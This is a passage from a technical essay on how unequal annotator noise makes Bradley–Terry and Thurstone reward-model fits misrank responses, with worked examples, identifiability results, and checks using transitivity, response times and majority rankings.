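- for B, (y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε, so 2y − x = 4ε

The first equation gives y = 2x − 2ε. Substituting this into the second gives 3x = 8ε, so A gets 8ε/3 and B gets 10ε/3. The fit ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B and A to C.

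The reversal does not require a tiny ε. Xing notes that it persists at ε = 0.4, where annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. B then wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, and the exact fitted rewards are 1.11 for B and 0.98 for A.

The fit combines direct and indirect evidence about A and B. The direct comparison puts A ahead by ε. The indirect comparison through C puts A behind by 4ε, because A beats C by ε and B beats C by 5ε. With three items, least squares gives the direct comparison a weight of ⅔ and the indirect one ⅓, so the fitted gap is ⅔ε − ⅓(4ε) = −⅔ε. With n items on a balanced schedule, the direct comparison has a weight of 2/n and each indirect comparison through another item has a weight of 1/n, so the direct comparison gets a fifth of the weight when there are ten items.

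For three items and small log odds, the order of A and B flips when the log odds of B over C exceed those of A over C by more than twice the log odds of A over B. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, β for comparing B with C must be more than twice the sum of β for comparing A with B and β for comparing A with C. If A is equally hard to compare with B and C, β for comparing B with C must be more than four times β for either comparison involving A.

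Comparing A with B more than twice as often as each other pair would restore the order, and at ε = 0.4 about 1.4 times as often is enough. Discarding every comparison of A with C would also restore it, because A and B would then be compared only directly. But both remedies require the developer to know which pairs are noisy. A more reliable remedy is to make the hard comparisons easier, for example by showing annotators how each program performs on a set of tests. If β becomes equal for all pairs, the reversal disappears.

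Human judgments can have this structure. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which the psychologists Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles.

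In a balanced fit to these figures, the similar rectangle wins 32.5% of its comparisons and the dissimilar one wins 41.5%, so the fit ranks the dissimilar one higher even though their areas are equal. If the similar rectangle were slightly larger and the other percentages stayed the same, the fit would still rank it last unless it won more than 59% of its comparisons with the dissimilar one. The noise depends on which two rectangles are compared, since the large rectangle is easy to judge against the similar one and hard to judge against the dissimilar one.

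### Noise that belongs to the item

In Thurstone's Case III, each item has its own spread. Let A have mean 1 and spread 3, B mean 0.8 and spread 0.2, and C mean 0 and spread 0.2. A might be a long, uneven answer, and B and C short, plain ones. The three win probabilities are

- A over B: Φ(0.2/√9.04) = 0.53
- A over C: Φ(1/√9.04) = 0.63
- B over C: Φ(0.8/√0.08) = 0.998

On a balanced schedule, A wins 58% of its comparisons and B wins 74%. A Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward of 1.74, A 1.25 and C zero, so A, the best item, comes second. A's large spread moves both of its win probabilities toward one half. This greatly lowers its win rate against C, which A would otherwise beat almost every time. B still beats C almost every time and loses to A only narrowly. With the other numbers unchanged, the reversal begins once A's spread reaches about 1, or five times that of B and C.

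The same noise helps an item against stronger opponents, because it raises the item's low chance of winning toward one half. The second row of the table reverses the first example, so that A is the worst item and C the best. The third row adds a strong opponent to the first example.

| Items (mean, spread) | Truly better of A and B | A's win rate | B's win rate | Fit ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
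| A (1, 3), B (0.8, 0.2), C (0, 0.2) | A | 58% | 74% | B |
| A (0, 3), B (0.2, 0.2), C (1, 0.2) | B | 42% | 26% | A |
| A (1, 3), B (0.8, 0.2), C (0, 0.2), D (1.8, 0.2) | A | 52% | 49% | A |

In the third row, A gains about as much against D as it loses against C, so the correct order returns. The fit thus moves a noisy item toward the middle of the items it is compared with. It will tend to undervalue good but ambiguous responses when most responses in a dataset are poor, and to overvalue poor but ambiguous ones when most are good.

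A gambling experiment shows the same dependence on opponents. In 2012, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer offered students pairs of simple lotteries, with results reported by He and Natenzon. For each student, the experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery until the student was about equally likely to choose either. They then paired each with a third lottery that resembled the low-risk one. When the third lottery was clearly better than the low-risk one, students chose the low-risk lottery over it 5% of the time and the high-risk lottery over it 22% of the time. When the third lottery was clearly worse, they chose the low-risk lottery 96% of the time and the high-risk lottery 67% of the time.

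If a single-scale fit used only the high-risk lottery, the low-risk lottery and the better third one, with equally many comparisons of each pair, it would rank high risk above low risk. If the worse third lottery replaced the better one, the fit would rank low risk above high risk, even though the students' choices between the two original lotteries are the same in both cases. He and Natenzon attribute the pattern to how easily people can compare particular lotteries, so the noise depends on the pair being compared. In a set of three, however, it has the same effect as a large spread for the high-risk lottery.

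### Mosteller's analysis of one aberrant spread

The statistician Frederick Mosteller studied a simple version of item noise in 1951. The usual way to fit Case V was to convert each observed proportion into a normal deviate (the z for which Φ(z) equals the proportion) and average the deviates for each item. Mosteller showed that this procedure gives a least-squares fit. In the second part of *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (1951), he asked what happens when one item's standard deviation differs from the others. He found that the fit spaces all the other items correctly and misplaces only that one.

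The averages show why. Suppose that there are n items, and that all have spread σ except one, which has spread τ. Measure rewards in units that make the difference between two ordinary items have a standard deviation of 1. The deviate for a pair of ordinary items then equals their true gap. For a pair that includes the odd item, it equals the gap times

k = √(2σ²/(σ² + τ²)),

which is below 1 if the odd item is noisier than the rest. Each ordinary item has n − 1 deviates at full scale, counting zero against itself, and one deviate scaled by k. Averaging therefore multiplies every gap between ordinary items by the same factor, (n − 1 + k)/n, which does not affect their relative spacing. The odd item's distance from the mean of the others shrinks by k instead. Measured against the spacing of the others, its distance changes by a factor of

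nk/(n − 1 + k).

In a set of ten items, an item with twice the usual spread keeps 66% of its true distance from the mean of the others. It therefore drops below another item on the same side of the mean if that item's true distance is between 66% and 100% of its own. An item with half the usual spread ends up 23% too far from the mean. An item exactly at the mean stays in the right place whatever its spread.

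In the example with A, B and C, the factor is only 0.13. The mean of B and C is 0.4, so the fit moves A from 1 to 0.48, well below B at 0.8. The Bradley–Terry fit, rescaled to match, puts A at 0.57. The two results differ slightly because the methods weight extreme proportions differently, but both wrongly rank A below B.

Estimating a spread for each item would remove the error if the Case III model is right and the data are rich enough. Thurstone tried this in 1932 with 250 Chicago high school students, who chose which of two nationalities they would rather associate with for all 78 pairs of 13 groups. Allowing unequal spreads reduced the average error in the predicted proportions from 3.6 to 2.5 percentage points. It changed the estimated positions of the groups with the largest spreads the most. Extra parameters would improve almost any fit, so the smaller error is only modest evidence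 that the spreads differ. Each student judged each pair once, so a large spread might mean that students disagreed about a group, not that individual students were unsure.

Thurstone's calculation also assumed that the spreads were fairly similar. *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) removed that restriction. Without estimates of the spreads, a developer can still reduce the bias by choosing opponents on both sides of an ambiguous item, as with D in the table, or by comparing the close contenders with each other more often.

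### Noise that belongs to the prompt

A reward model that calculates rewards from features can be wrong even when it reproduces every choice probability in its training data. Suppose the true reward is a response's style plus twice its accuracy. On hard prompts, such as medical questions, the responses differ only in accuracy, and β is 0.4. On easy prompts, such as requests for a birthday message, the responses differ only in style, and β is 2.

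The log odds per unit of difference are then

- 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for accuracy, on hard prompts
- 2 × 1 = 2 for style, on easy prompts

The pooled fit gives exactly these weights, 0.8 and 2. It predicts every probability correctly, so no model could have a lower loss on the training pairs or on new pairs of the same two kinds. All the log odds are differences between fitted rewards, so they also satisfy Xing's cycle criterion.

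The mistake appears when the two responses differ in both features. If one is ahead by one unit of accuracy and the other by one unit of style, the accurate response is truly better by 2 − 1 = 1, but the fitted rewards put it behind by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The model therefore predicts that annotators will choose the accurate response 23% of the time, when they would actually choose it 60% of the time at β = 0.4 and 88% at β = 2.

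Training a language model on these rewards would magnify the problem. A response that loses one unit of accuracy must gain at least two units of style to be as good as before, but its fitted reward rises if it gains more than 0.4 units. A response that gains between 0.4 and two units is therefore worse but gets a higher reward.

For a trade of one unit against one unit, the order reverses when the ratio of the two β's is larger than the ratio of the true weights. Here the β's differ by a factor of 5 and the weights by a factor of 2, so the order reverses. If β were 0.4 on hard prompts and 0.7 on easy ones, the fitted weights would be 0.8 and 0.7. Those weights understate the importance of accuracy but still give the correct order for this trade.

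A separate scale for each prompt would not by itself solve the problem, because the hard prompts provide no evidence about style and the easy ones provide none about accuracy. An annotator with β = 1 everywhere and true weights of 0.8 and 2 would produce the same choice probabilities.

Developers could instead collect pairs that differ in both features. Suppose a third of the comparisons are on mixed prompts, where accuracy and style vary independently and β is 1, and the remaining two thirds are divided equally between hard and easy prompts. If differences in each feature are small and equally variable wherever they occur, the fitted weights are the averages of the weights from the prompts that test each feature:

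- accuracy: (0.8 + 2)/2 = 1.4
- style: (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5

The fit still gets the one-for-one trade wrong, but by a small margin. The mixed prompts have to make up more than three eighths of the data to correct it.

### Choosing a favorite from three or more

Some interfaces show an annotator several responses and record only the favorite. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes each response's probability of being chosen proportional to the exponential of its reward, so a response chosen more often gets a higher fitted reward. Collecting judgments this way introduces a bias that is absent when annotators directly compare two equally good responses.

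Evans, Rivest and Stark (2018), in *Leading the Field*, consider items whose scores are independent normal variables with equal means and different spreads. In any pair, each item wins half the time. But they prove that among three or more items, the one with the largest spread is most likely to come first, the one with the second-largest spread is next most likely, and so on. They were motivated by the observation that small schools often have the highest average test scores. An average over fewer students varies more, so a small school is more likely to top the table even if all students come from the same population.

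An item comes first when its perceived value exceeds M, the highest perceived value among its opponents. A larger spread in the item's own perceived value makes this more likely when M is above the common mean and less likely when M is below it. With one opponent, M is equally likely to be above or below the mean by any given amount, so the two effects cancel. With two opponents, M is above the mean three quarters of the time, because it is below only if both opponents are. The gain then outweighs the loss, so the item's chance of coming first grows with its spread. Evans and colleagues note that essentially the same proof works for any symmetric distribution with a density.

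For three items, they also give the probability that item 1 comes first:

(1/2π) arccos(−σ₁² / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)(σ₁² + σ₃²))).

If A has spread 3 and B and C each have spread 1, A comes first 43% of the time, and B and C each come first 29% of the time. By symmetry, A also comes last 43% of the time, but an interface that records only favorites does not capture those last places.

This advantage can outweigh a real difference in quality. If A's mean is lowered by 0.3, A becomes the worst of the three, and B and C each beat it in 54% of direct comparisons. But A still comes first in 39% of the three-way choices, against about 30% for each of the others. Fitting rewards to these favorites gives A a reward 0.25 higher than B's and C's, while fitting them to balanced pairwise comparisons correctly ranks A last. A remains the most frequent favorite until its mean is almost 0.8 below the others.

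The reversal requires a large enough difference in spreads and a small enough difference in means. Evans and colleagues show that if all the errors have the same distribution, an item with a better mean is at least as likely to come first as one with a worse mean. Collecting full rankings and splitting them into all their pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, removes the special advantage of a noisy item, because each pair then has the same probabilities as a direct comparison. The result still depends on whether an item faces strong or weak opponents.

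### Checks for a reversal

Repeated comparisons of the same items can provide some evidence of unequal noise. The Bradley–Terry model and Case V both satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if most annotators prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two majorities. In the Case III example, annotators prefer A to B 53% of the time and B to C 99.8% of the time, but A to C only 63% of the time, which violates the condition.

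On a balanced schedule where every item has its own free reward, a reversal is impossible without such a violation. Suppose that most annotators prefer A to B and that strong transitivity holds. Then A does at least as well as B against any third item:

- If B beats the third item, A must beat it at least as often.
- If the third item beats A, it must beat B at least as often.
- Otherwise A beats or ties with the third item, and B loses to it or ties with it.

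A also wins the direct comparison, so its average win rate is higher than B's.

A violation of strong transitivity does not prove a reversal, though. He and Natenzon cite an experiment in which female túngara frogs chose between the recorded calls of males. The frogs chose call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in only 69%. This violates strong transitivity, but B has the highest average win rate, at 66% against 60.5% for A, so a balanced fit still ranks the calls in the same order as the majorities.

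People also frequently violate strong transitivity, though they often satisfy weaker conditions, according to a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues that He and Natenzon quote. The statistician L. J. Savage imagined a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child reliably chooses a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but still hesitates between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as reliably as over the plain bicycle.

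With few comparisons, developers may miss a violation of Case V. Mosteller devised a test of whether Case V fits a set of proportions, and calculated its power for three items that are close together. With 48 judgments per pair, the test rejects the model only 16% of the time when one proportion is 12.5 percentage points away from the value implied by the others. It rejects a true model 5% of the time. He also warned that the test is unlikely to detect one item with an unusual spread if that item lies near the mean of the set. Preference datasets with one comparison per prompt cannot support such a test.

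Checking for cycles among the majorities is simpler but will not reveal these reversals. In a cycle, most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The absence of such cycles is weak stochastic transitivity, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) equates with transitivity of the majority preference relation. In Case III, the probability that i beats j is Φ applied to the difference in their means divided by a positive number, so it exceeds one half exactly when i has the higher mean, whatever the spreads. The majorities therefore always follow the order of the means and cannot form a cycle.

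He and Natenzon prove a stronger result for Thurstone's normal model, even with correlated errors. If most annotators prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must be larger than the smaller of the other two majorities, unless all three are equal. The proof relies on the standard deviation of the difference between two perceived values behaving like a distance, so the standard deviation for A and C is never more than the sum of those for A and B and for B and C. Xing's log odds of ε, 5ε and ε narrowly fail this condition, because the majority for A over C only equals the smaller of the other two. Case III therefore cannot produce exactly those probabilities, even though they contain no cyclic majority.

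The result for Case III depends on the shape of the noise. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that independent errors with the same distribution cannot produce cyclic majorities, and contrasts this with intransitive dice, whose means and variances differ. For example, suppose A always has a perceived value of 3, B has a value of 2 with probability 0.6 and 6 otherwise, and C has a value of 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64%, and C beats A 60%. This cycle depends on the skew in B's and C's values. Normal errors are symmetric, so the perceived difference between two items is equally likely to fall above or below the true gap.

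A cycle in real data might therefore come from skewed noise, a bias unrelated to quality, or differing preferences among annotators. Normal noise with unequal spreads never produces a cycle. In the Case III example, most annotators prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so checking for cyclic majorities would not reveal that the fit wrongly ranks B first.

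## Theory: what comparisons alone reveal about noise and reward

A fit that used the correct β for every comparison would avoid these reversals. Developers rarely know the β's, but they can try to estimate them from the comparisons along with the rewards. This can work only if the rewards and β's are identified, meaning that unlimited comparisons would determine them uniquely. Some harmless ambiguity always remains, since multiplying every reward by ten and dividing every β by ten changes no choice probability, and neither does adding a constant to every reward. Any further ambiguity depends on whether the noise varies by pair, item, prompt or annotator.

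### When every pair has its own β

Votes on a single pair reveal only the product β_ij(r_i − r_j), which is why a close pair and a large hidden difference can look the same. Xing proves that comparing many items with one another does not help. Take any rewards v that put the majority's choice first in every compared pair, and set

β_ij = ℓ_ij / (v_i − v_j),

where ℓ_ij is the observed log odds. These coefficients are positive and reproduce every choice probability exactly.

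In Xing's three-item reversal, the log odds were ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. Here are three of the explanations that fit:

| Rewards of A, B and C | β for A and B | β for A and C | β for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | ε | ε/2 | 5ε |
| 100, 1, 0 | ε/99 | ε/100 | 5ε |
| 2, 1.99, 0 | 100ε | ε/2 | 2.5ε |

All of them put A first and C last, so the votes identify the order, even though a single-scale fit gets it wrong. But A may be far better than B or barely better. If annotators had compared A and B only with C, we would know only that both beat C, not which of the two is better.

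If something unrelated to merit also affects the votes, they no longer identify the order of the rewards either. Suppose the log odds are η_ij + β_ij(r_i − r_j), and each pair can have its own η. Then any rewards fit, even ones that are highest for an option that lost every vote, because η_ij can make up the difference between β_ij(r_i − r_j) and the observed log odds. Xing concludes that a larger network, a Bayesian prior or more comparisons cannot by themselves recover the rewards. A prior would still produce an answer, but the prior, not the votes, would determine which of the fitting explanations is chosen.

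The same ambiguity appears in the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as the parameters move away from their true values. For one comparison with gap Δ and probability p = σ(βΔ), the information about Δ and β together is p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (β², βΔ) and (βΔ, Δ²). This matrix has determinant β²Δ² − (βΔ)² = 0 and rank one, so the data provide information only about the product βΔ. For example, multiplying the gap by 1.01 and dividing β by 1.01 leaves the likelihood unchanged. More votes on the same pair don't remove the ambiguity, because a thousand votes multiply the matrix by a thousand and its determinant remains zero.

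A low β is expensive even when its value is known. The information in one label about the gap is then β²p(1 − p), which is at most β²/4. For a close pair, one pick at β = 3 is therefore worth about 36 picks at β = 0.5. Xing also asks how many labels it takes to tell whether the gap is δ or −δ, in other words which item is better. To keep the chance of a mistake at or below α, any method needs at least

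n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. Take the earlier pair with a large hidden difference, where the gap is 2 and β is 0.05. For a 5% chance of error, the bound is 324 labels, and a simple majority vote needs about 1,080. If better tools raised β to 3, a single label would be enough.

This affects the choice of what to label next. In a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed β, the most informative comparison is one that splits annotators evenly. But Xing points out that an even split may also mean that β is close to zero, in which case the label is random and gives no information about the reward. A developer who always asked about the most contested pairs could spend much of the budget on pairs that annotators can't judge.

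### When every item has its own spread

Thurstone's Case III is more promising, because an item's spread is the same in all its comparisons. With n items there are n rewards and n spreads. Setting one item's reward to 0 and its spread to 1 leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs supplies one equation.

| Items | Unknowns | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
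| 9 | 16 | 36 |

Thurstone concluded that solving for the spreads takes at least four items. The earlier example shows why three are not enough. A had mean 1 and spread 3, B had mean 0.8 and spread 0.2, and C had mean 0 and spread 0.2. Annotators preferred A to B 53% of the time, A to C 63% and B to C 99.8%. The same three probabilities result if A has a mean of about 1.58 and a spread of about 4.75, B has a mean of about 1.26 and a spread of 0.4, and C is unchanged. So these comparisons cannot show whether B is as ambiguous as C or twice as ambiguous.

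Having enough equations is necessary but does not guarantee a solution. If four items have equal means, annotators split evenly on every pair whatever the spreads are. Counting equations also assumes that annotators compare every pair often enough to reveal its probability. An InstructGPT labeler's ranking of nine responses covered 36 pairs, more than twice the number of unknowns, but gave only one choice per pair. A reward model that predicts spreads from the text can pool evidence from similar responses, but its estimates depend on which responses the network treats as similar.

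The count also relies on the assumption that impressions of different items are uncorrelated. Cattelan gives two versions of an example with three items. In the first, the impressions are independent and each has a variance of 1, as in Case V. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with a covariance of 0.125 between the first and second items and 0.375 between the second and third. The difference between any two impressions has a variance of 2 in both versions, so the choice probabilities are identical. Someone who assumed independence would conclude that the items are equally ambiguous, even though the second may have twice the variance of the first. Tsai, in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, makes the general point that neither Case III nor Case V uniquely describes paired-comparison data.

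Recording which annotator made each choice adds some information, because it shows which judgments tend to go together. But Cattelan notes that even when every annotator compares every pair, the full set of variances and covariances is not identified without further restrictions. An estimated spread is therefore only as reliable as the assumption made about correlation. Assuming no correlation is doubtful for two responses that share most of their text, since a reader who likes one will probably like the other.

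### When every prompt has its own scale

Khorasani and colleagues note that multiplying all of a prompt's rewards and its noise scale by the same factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. So when each prompt has its own noise scale, each also has its own unit of reward.

This matters when a developer averages rewards across prompts, but not when they generate several responses to one prompt and keep the best. Suppose a developer tests two language models on a vague prompt, where β = 0.5, and a precise one, where β = 3. The first model's response is better by 2 on the vague prompt, and the second model's is better by 1 on the precise prompt, so the first model is ahead by 0.5 on average. A single-scale fit multiplies each gap by its β, which puts the first model ahead by 1 on the vague prompt and behind by 3 on the precise one. In the fitted average, the second model is ahead by 1.

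Unequal noise also affects reinforcement learning. With a penalty coefficient of 1, a true reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by e³, or about 20, on the precise prompt, but only by e^0.5, or about 1.6, on the vague one. Training moves the model in the right direction on both prompts, but much further on the precise one. A developer might welcome the smaller shift where people disagree about what is good, but not where the better answer is merely hard to recognize.

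Assumptions about features can put rewards for different prompts on a common scale. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) describes the same scaling ambiguity in a model where measured properties of each comparison, called covariates, also affect the choice. One way to remove the ambiguity is to fix the coefficient of one covariate at 1. If that covariate were the time a user waits for a response, every reward would be measured in seconds of waiting. Rewards on different prompts would then be comparable if a second of waiting were equally bad for the user on every prompt, an assumption that choices on separate prompts could not confirm.

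### When every annotator has a personal β

Annotator noise is the most favorable case. If annotators a and b share the same values, their log odds for a pair with reward gap Δ are β_aΔ and β_bΔ, so the ratio of their log odds is β_a/β_b for every pair. We can therefore use the ratio to estimate the relative coefficients, and check whether the annotators do share values by testing whether it is constant across pairs.

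In the table below, Ana has β = 3 and Ben has β = 0.5. Cleo has different tastes.

| True gap for Ana and Ben | Ana's log odds | Ben's log odds | Cleo's log odds | Ana ÷ Ben | Ana ÷ Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 (82%) | 0.25 (56%) | 0.9 (71%) | 6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3 (95%) | 0.5 (62%) | −0.3 (43%) | 6 | −10 |
| 2 | 6 (99.8%) | 1 (73%) | 2.1 (89%) | 6 | 2.9 |

Ana and Ben can differ by more than 30 percentage points on a pair and still pass the test. Cleo's ratio to Ana varies, even in sign, so no value of β can turn Ana's preferences into Cleo's.

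Once the ratios are known, a fit can give each annotator a separate β and recover the rewards up to one common unit. The annotators need not judge all the same pairs, but their comparisons must overlap enough to provide at least one common nonzero gap. If a dataset does not record who made each pick, only the pooled curve can be estimated.

The test needs many judgments from each person. After 100 judgments of the first pair, Ben's log odds of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.2, so the ratio would be very imprecise. Ana makes a mistake on the third pair about once in 400 judgments, which makes log odds near 6 equally hard to measure. A more practical method is to fit all the pairs together twice, once with shared rewards and a β for each annotator and once with separate rewards for each annotator, and see whether the second fit is clearly better.

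The ratio can vary even when two annotators have the same tastes. An annotator who knows chemistry but not law will have a higher β on chemistry questions, so the ratio will change with the topic. If one annotator tends to pick whichever response comes first, this adds a constant η to that annotator's log odds, and plotting one annotator's log odds against the other's gives a straight line that does not pass through the origin. The ratio will also vary if the errors are not logistic. A weaker check that avoids this last problem is whether both annotators find the same pairs easy and the same pairs hard. They should if they have the same tastes and each chooses the better item more often when the gap is larger.

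### Absolute ratings and known margins

Comparisons alone can't determine the units of reward because they contain no fixed quantity to measure against. The most direct fix is to calibrate β by having annotators judge some items whose rewards the developer already knows. Another is to ask annotators about responses one at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two absolute quality thresholds are enough to identify the mean and spread of each response's reward.

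Let the lower threshold be τ₁ and the upper one τ₂; they might separate bad responses from acceptable ones and acceptable ones from excellent ones. If a response has mean r and spread s, its perceived value exceeds threshold k with probability Φ((r − τ_k)/s). Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal deviates for the two observed proportions. Then r − τ₁ = sz₁ and r − τ₂ = sz₂, and solving these equations gives

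s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + sz₁.

Set the thresholds at 0 and 1, and suppose that 84% of judgments rate a response at least acceptable and 50% rate it excellent. The deviates are about 1 and 0, so the response has mean 1 and spread 1. If another response gets 69% and 50%, its deviates are about 0.5 and 0, so it has mean 1 and spread 2. Annotators comparing these two responses would split evenly, and no number of such votes would show that the second is twice as ambiguous. A single threshold would fix the zero point but not the scale, because multiplying all the rewards and spreads by the same factor would leave every probability unchanged.

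The thresholds have to mean the same thing for every response, but annotators differ on what counts as "acceptable", which is the problem that led developers to prefer comparisons. If the thresholds vary between annotators independently of the response, this variation adds the same amount to every estimated variance, so it would be more likely to hide real differences in spread than to create false ones. A standard that is stricter on some prompts than on others would do more harm, because it would make the scale of each prompt ambiguous again.

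Most preference datasets lack such grades, so Fang and colleagues create them by splitting scores from another reward model, or from a language model acting as judge, at two quantiles. Their theorem assumes that the grades and the comparisons reflect the same fluctuating human impression. Because these scores come from a model instead, the fitted spread may partly measure how hard they are to predict.

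Khorasani and colleagues show that known margins can also fix the unit. One way to understand their result is to imagine asking annotators whether one response is better than another by more than some margin c, expressed in units of reward. If the prompt's noise scale is q, the log odds of a yes are

t = (r_i − r_j − c)/q.

Suppose rewards are in dollars. A user picks response A over B 73% of the time when both are free, and 50% of the time when A costs a dollar more. The log odds fall from 1 to 0 as the margin rises by 1, so q is 1 and the gap is one dollar. On another prompt, the user picks A 62% of the time when both are free, and again 50% of the time when A costs a dollar more. The log odds fall by only 0.5, so q is 2, but the gap is still one dollar. Ordinary comparisons, which provide only the first percentage for each prompt, would suggest that the second gap is half as large.

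Their Theorem 4.1 states when margins are informative. The values of t for a set of comparisons under one prompt identify the noise scale and all the compared gaps if and only if no assignment of a number h to each response makes every margin equal h_i − h_j. If such numbers exist, replacing the noise scale q by aq and each reward r by ar + (1 − a)h leaves every t unchanged.

For three responses A, B and C, adding t for A over B to t for B over C and subtracting t for A over C cancels the rewards and leaves −(c_AB + c_BC − c_AC)/q. If all three margins are 1, this equals −1/q, which determines q. If c_AC is 2 instead, it is zero for any q, because the margins are then the differences between the numbers 2, 1 and 0 assigned to A, B and C. A nonzero margin is therefore not enough to determine q, and a single comparison of two different responses can never satisfy the condition.

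Existing data almost never satisfy this condition either. Khorasani and colleagues checked the training portions of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public preference datasets in which annotators also rate how strongly they prefer a response. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 meet the condition. Strength ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" also aren't margins in units of reward. In HelpSteer3, when all but one of a pair's annotators agreed on the better response, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96% of the time if their preference was weak and every time if it was strong. A strong preference may therefore indicate either a large reward gap or low noise, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

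The training method in the same paper therefore estimates the scale as a function of prompt features, pooling evidence across prompts. Khorasani and colleagues do not assume that this scale equals the annotators' noise, and they prove that differences in how much response length varies can alone make the fitted scales unequal. The method may still improve training, but an improvement would not show that the fitted scale measures the noise.

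### Response times

An annotator's response time may also contain information about the reward gap. The economics paper *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) defines an option's true value as the average of its fluctuating perceived value. It shows that if the noise can have any shape, choices alone reveal nothing about which option has the higher value. Logistic and normal noise are symmetric, so the majority favors the better option, but skewed noise can make the majority favor the worse one.

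In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. The person's appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. They choose the sure payment 60% of the time, but its utility never exceeds the lottery's by more than 0.83, while the lottery's utility sometimes exceeds the sure payment's by as much as 2.31. The lottery's utility is about 0.05 higher on average, but an analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the sure payment's was higher.

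Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add the assumption, widely supported in psychology, that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference between the options. Their first theorem then gives a test that works for noise of any shape. Option x has at least as high a value as y if, for every time t, people choose x within time t at least as often as they choose y within time t.

The proof is short. Choices made within a given time are those in which the perceived difference v was larger than some k in either direction. The condition therefore says that P(v > k) ≥ P(v < −k) for every positive k. The average of v is the integral of P(v > k) − P(v < −k) over all such k, so it cannot be negative. ∎

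In the lottery example, the fastest choices all favor the lottery, but the total favors the sure payment. Neither option passes the test, so the analyst gets no answer instead of a wrong one. When the noise is symmetric, the option that the majority prefers always passes, so the extra caution doesn't prevent the analyst from getting an answer.

A second theorem allows noise to differ between pairs, as long as it is symmetric. Suppose annotators choose z over x with probability p, which is above one half, and the true gap is Δ. By symmetry, the perceived difference v exceeds 2Δ as often as it falls below zero, which happens with probability 1 − p. The cases where v exceeds 2Δ are the fastest choices of z, and they make up (1 − p)/p of all choices of z. The response time at that percentile therefore corresponds to a perceived difference of 2Δ, however noisy the pair is. If the time at the corresponding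 percentile is shorter for choices of z over y than for choices of z over x, then z is further above y than above x, so x is better than y, even if no one compared x and y directly.

Annotators chose the better item 52.5% of the time in both of the earlier pairs, one with a gap of 0.1 and β = 1, the other with a gap of 2 and β = 0.05. For both, the relevant point is about the 90th percentile of response times for correct choices. This point corresponds to a perceived difference of 0.2 in the first pair and 4 in the second, so the response time there should be shorter for the second pair. Response times would therefore distinguish the two pairs even though their vote shares are the same.

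This prediction also exposes a weakness in the model. A low β means that perceived values fluctuate widely, so the model predicts that annotators will judge the hidden pair quickly and be wrong almost half the time. That may describe someone skimming two fluent answers, but it does not describe someone who puzzles over two legal memos for an hour and then guesses. Comparing times between pairs also requires perceived difference to relate to time in the same way for every pair, but long responses take longer to read. The first theorem avoids this second problem because it uses one pair at a time. Xing did find that response times in a visual task carried information about the size of the gap, but that task had no long texts.

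Response times may also help to separate noise from preferences that no reward can represent. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combined response times with choice frequencies in two datasets. They found that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations were genuine, and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them.

### Using only the majorities

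A developer who needs only the order of the items can avoid estimating the noise. Zhang and Chen's maximum-score ranking, for example, looks for the ranking that agrees with the most picks. If the better item in a pair is picked with probability P, a ranking that orders the pair correctly agrees with a share P of the picks on average, and one that reverses it agrees with 1 − P. As long as P is above one half for every pair, the true ranking has the highest expected agreement on each of them. The size of P affects only how many comparisons are needed to find that ranking.

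In Xing's reversal with ε = 0.4, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The correct order agrees with 69% of their choices, while the order from the Bradley–Terry fit, which puts B first, agrees with 63%.

Zhang and Chen's guarantee requires annotators who lean toward the better item in every pair. It also requires that picks be independent and that no pair be more than a constant factor likelier to come up than another. Let n be the number of items, N the average number of comparisons per pair, and m the smallest value of 2P − 1 for any annotator and pair. Under these conditions, the share of wrongly ordered pairs approaches zero if Nm² is much larger than log(n)/n. This threshold shrinks as n grows, so a large set of items does not need many votes on each pair, because an item's place depends on its comparisons with all the others. However, the N needed to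 meet the condition grows as 1/m² when m shrinks. If the pair that sets m has small log odds, m is about βΔ/2, so 1/m² is about 4/(β²Δ²), which grows in the same way as Xing's lower bound.

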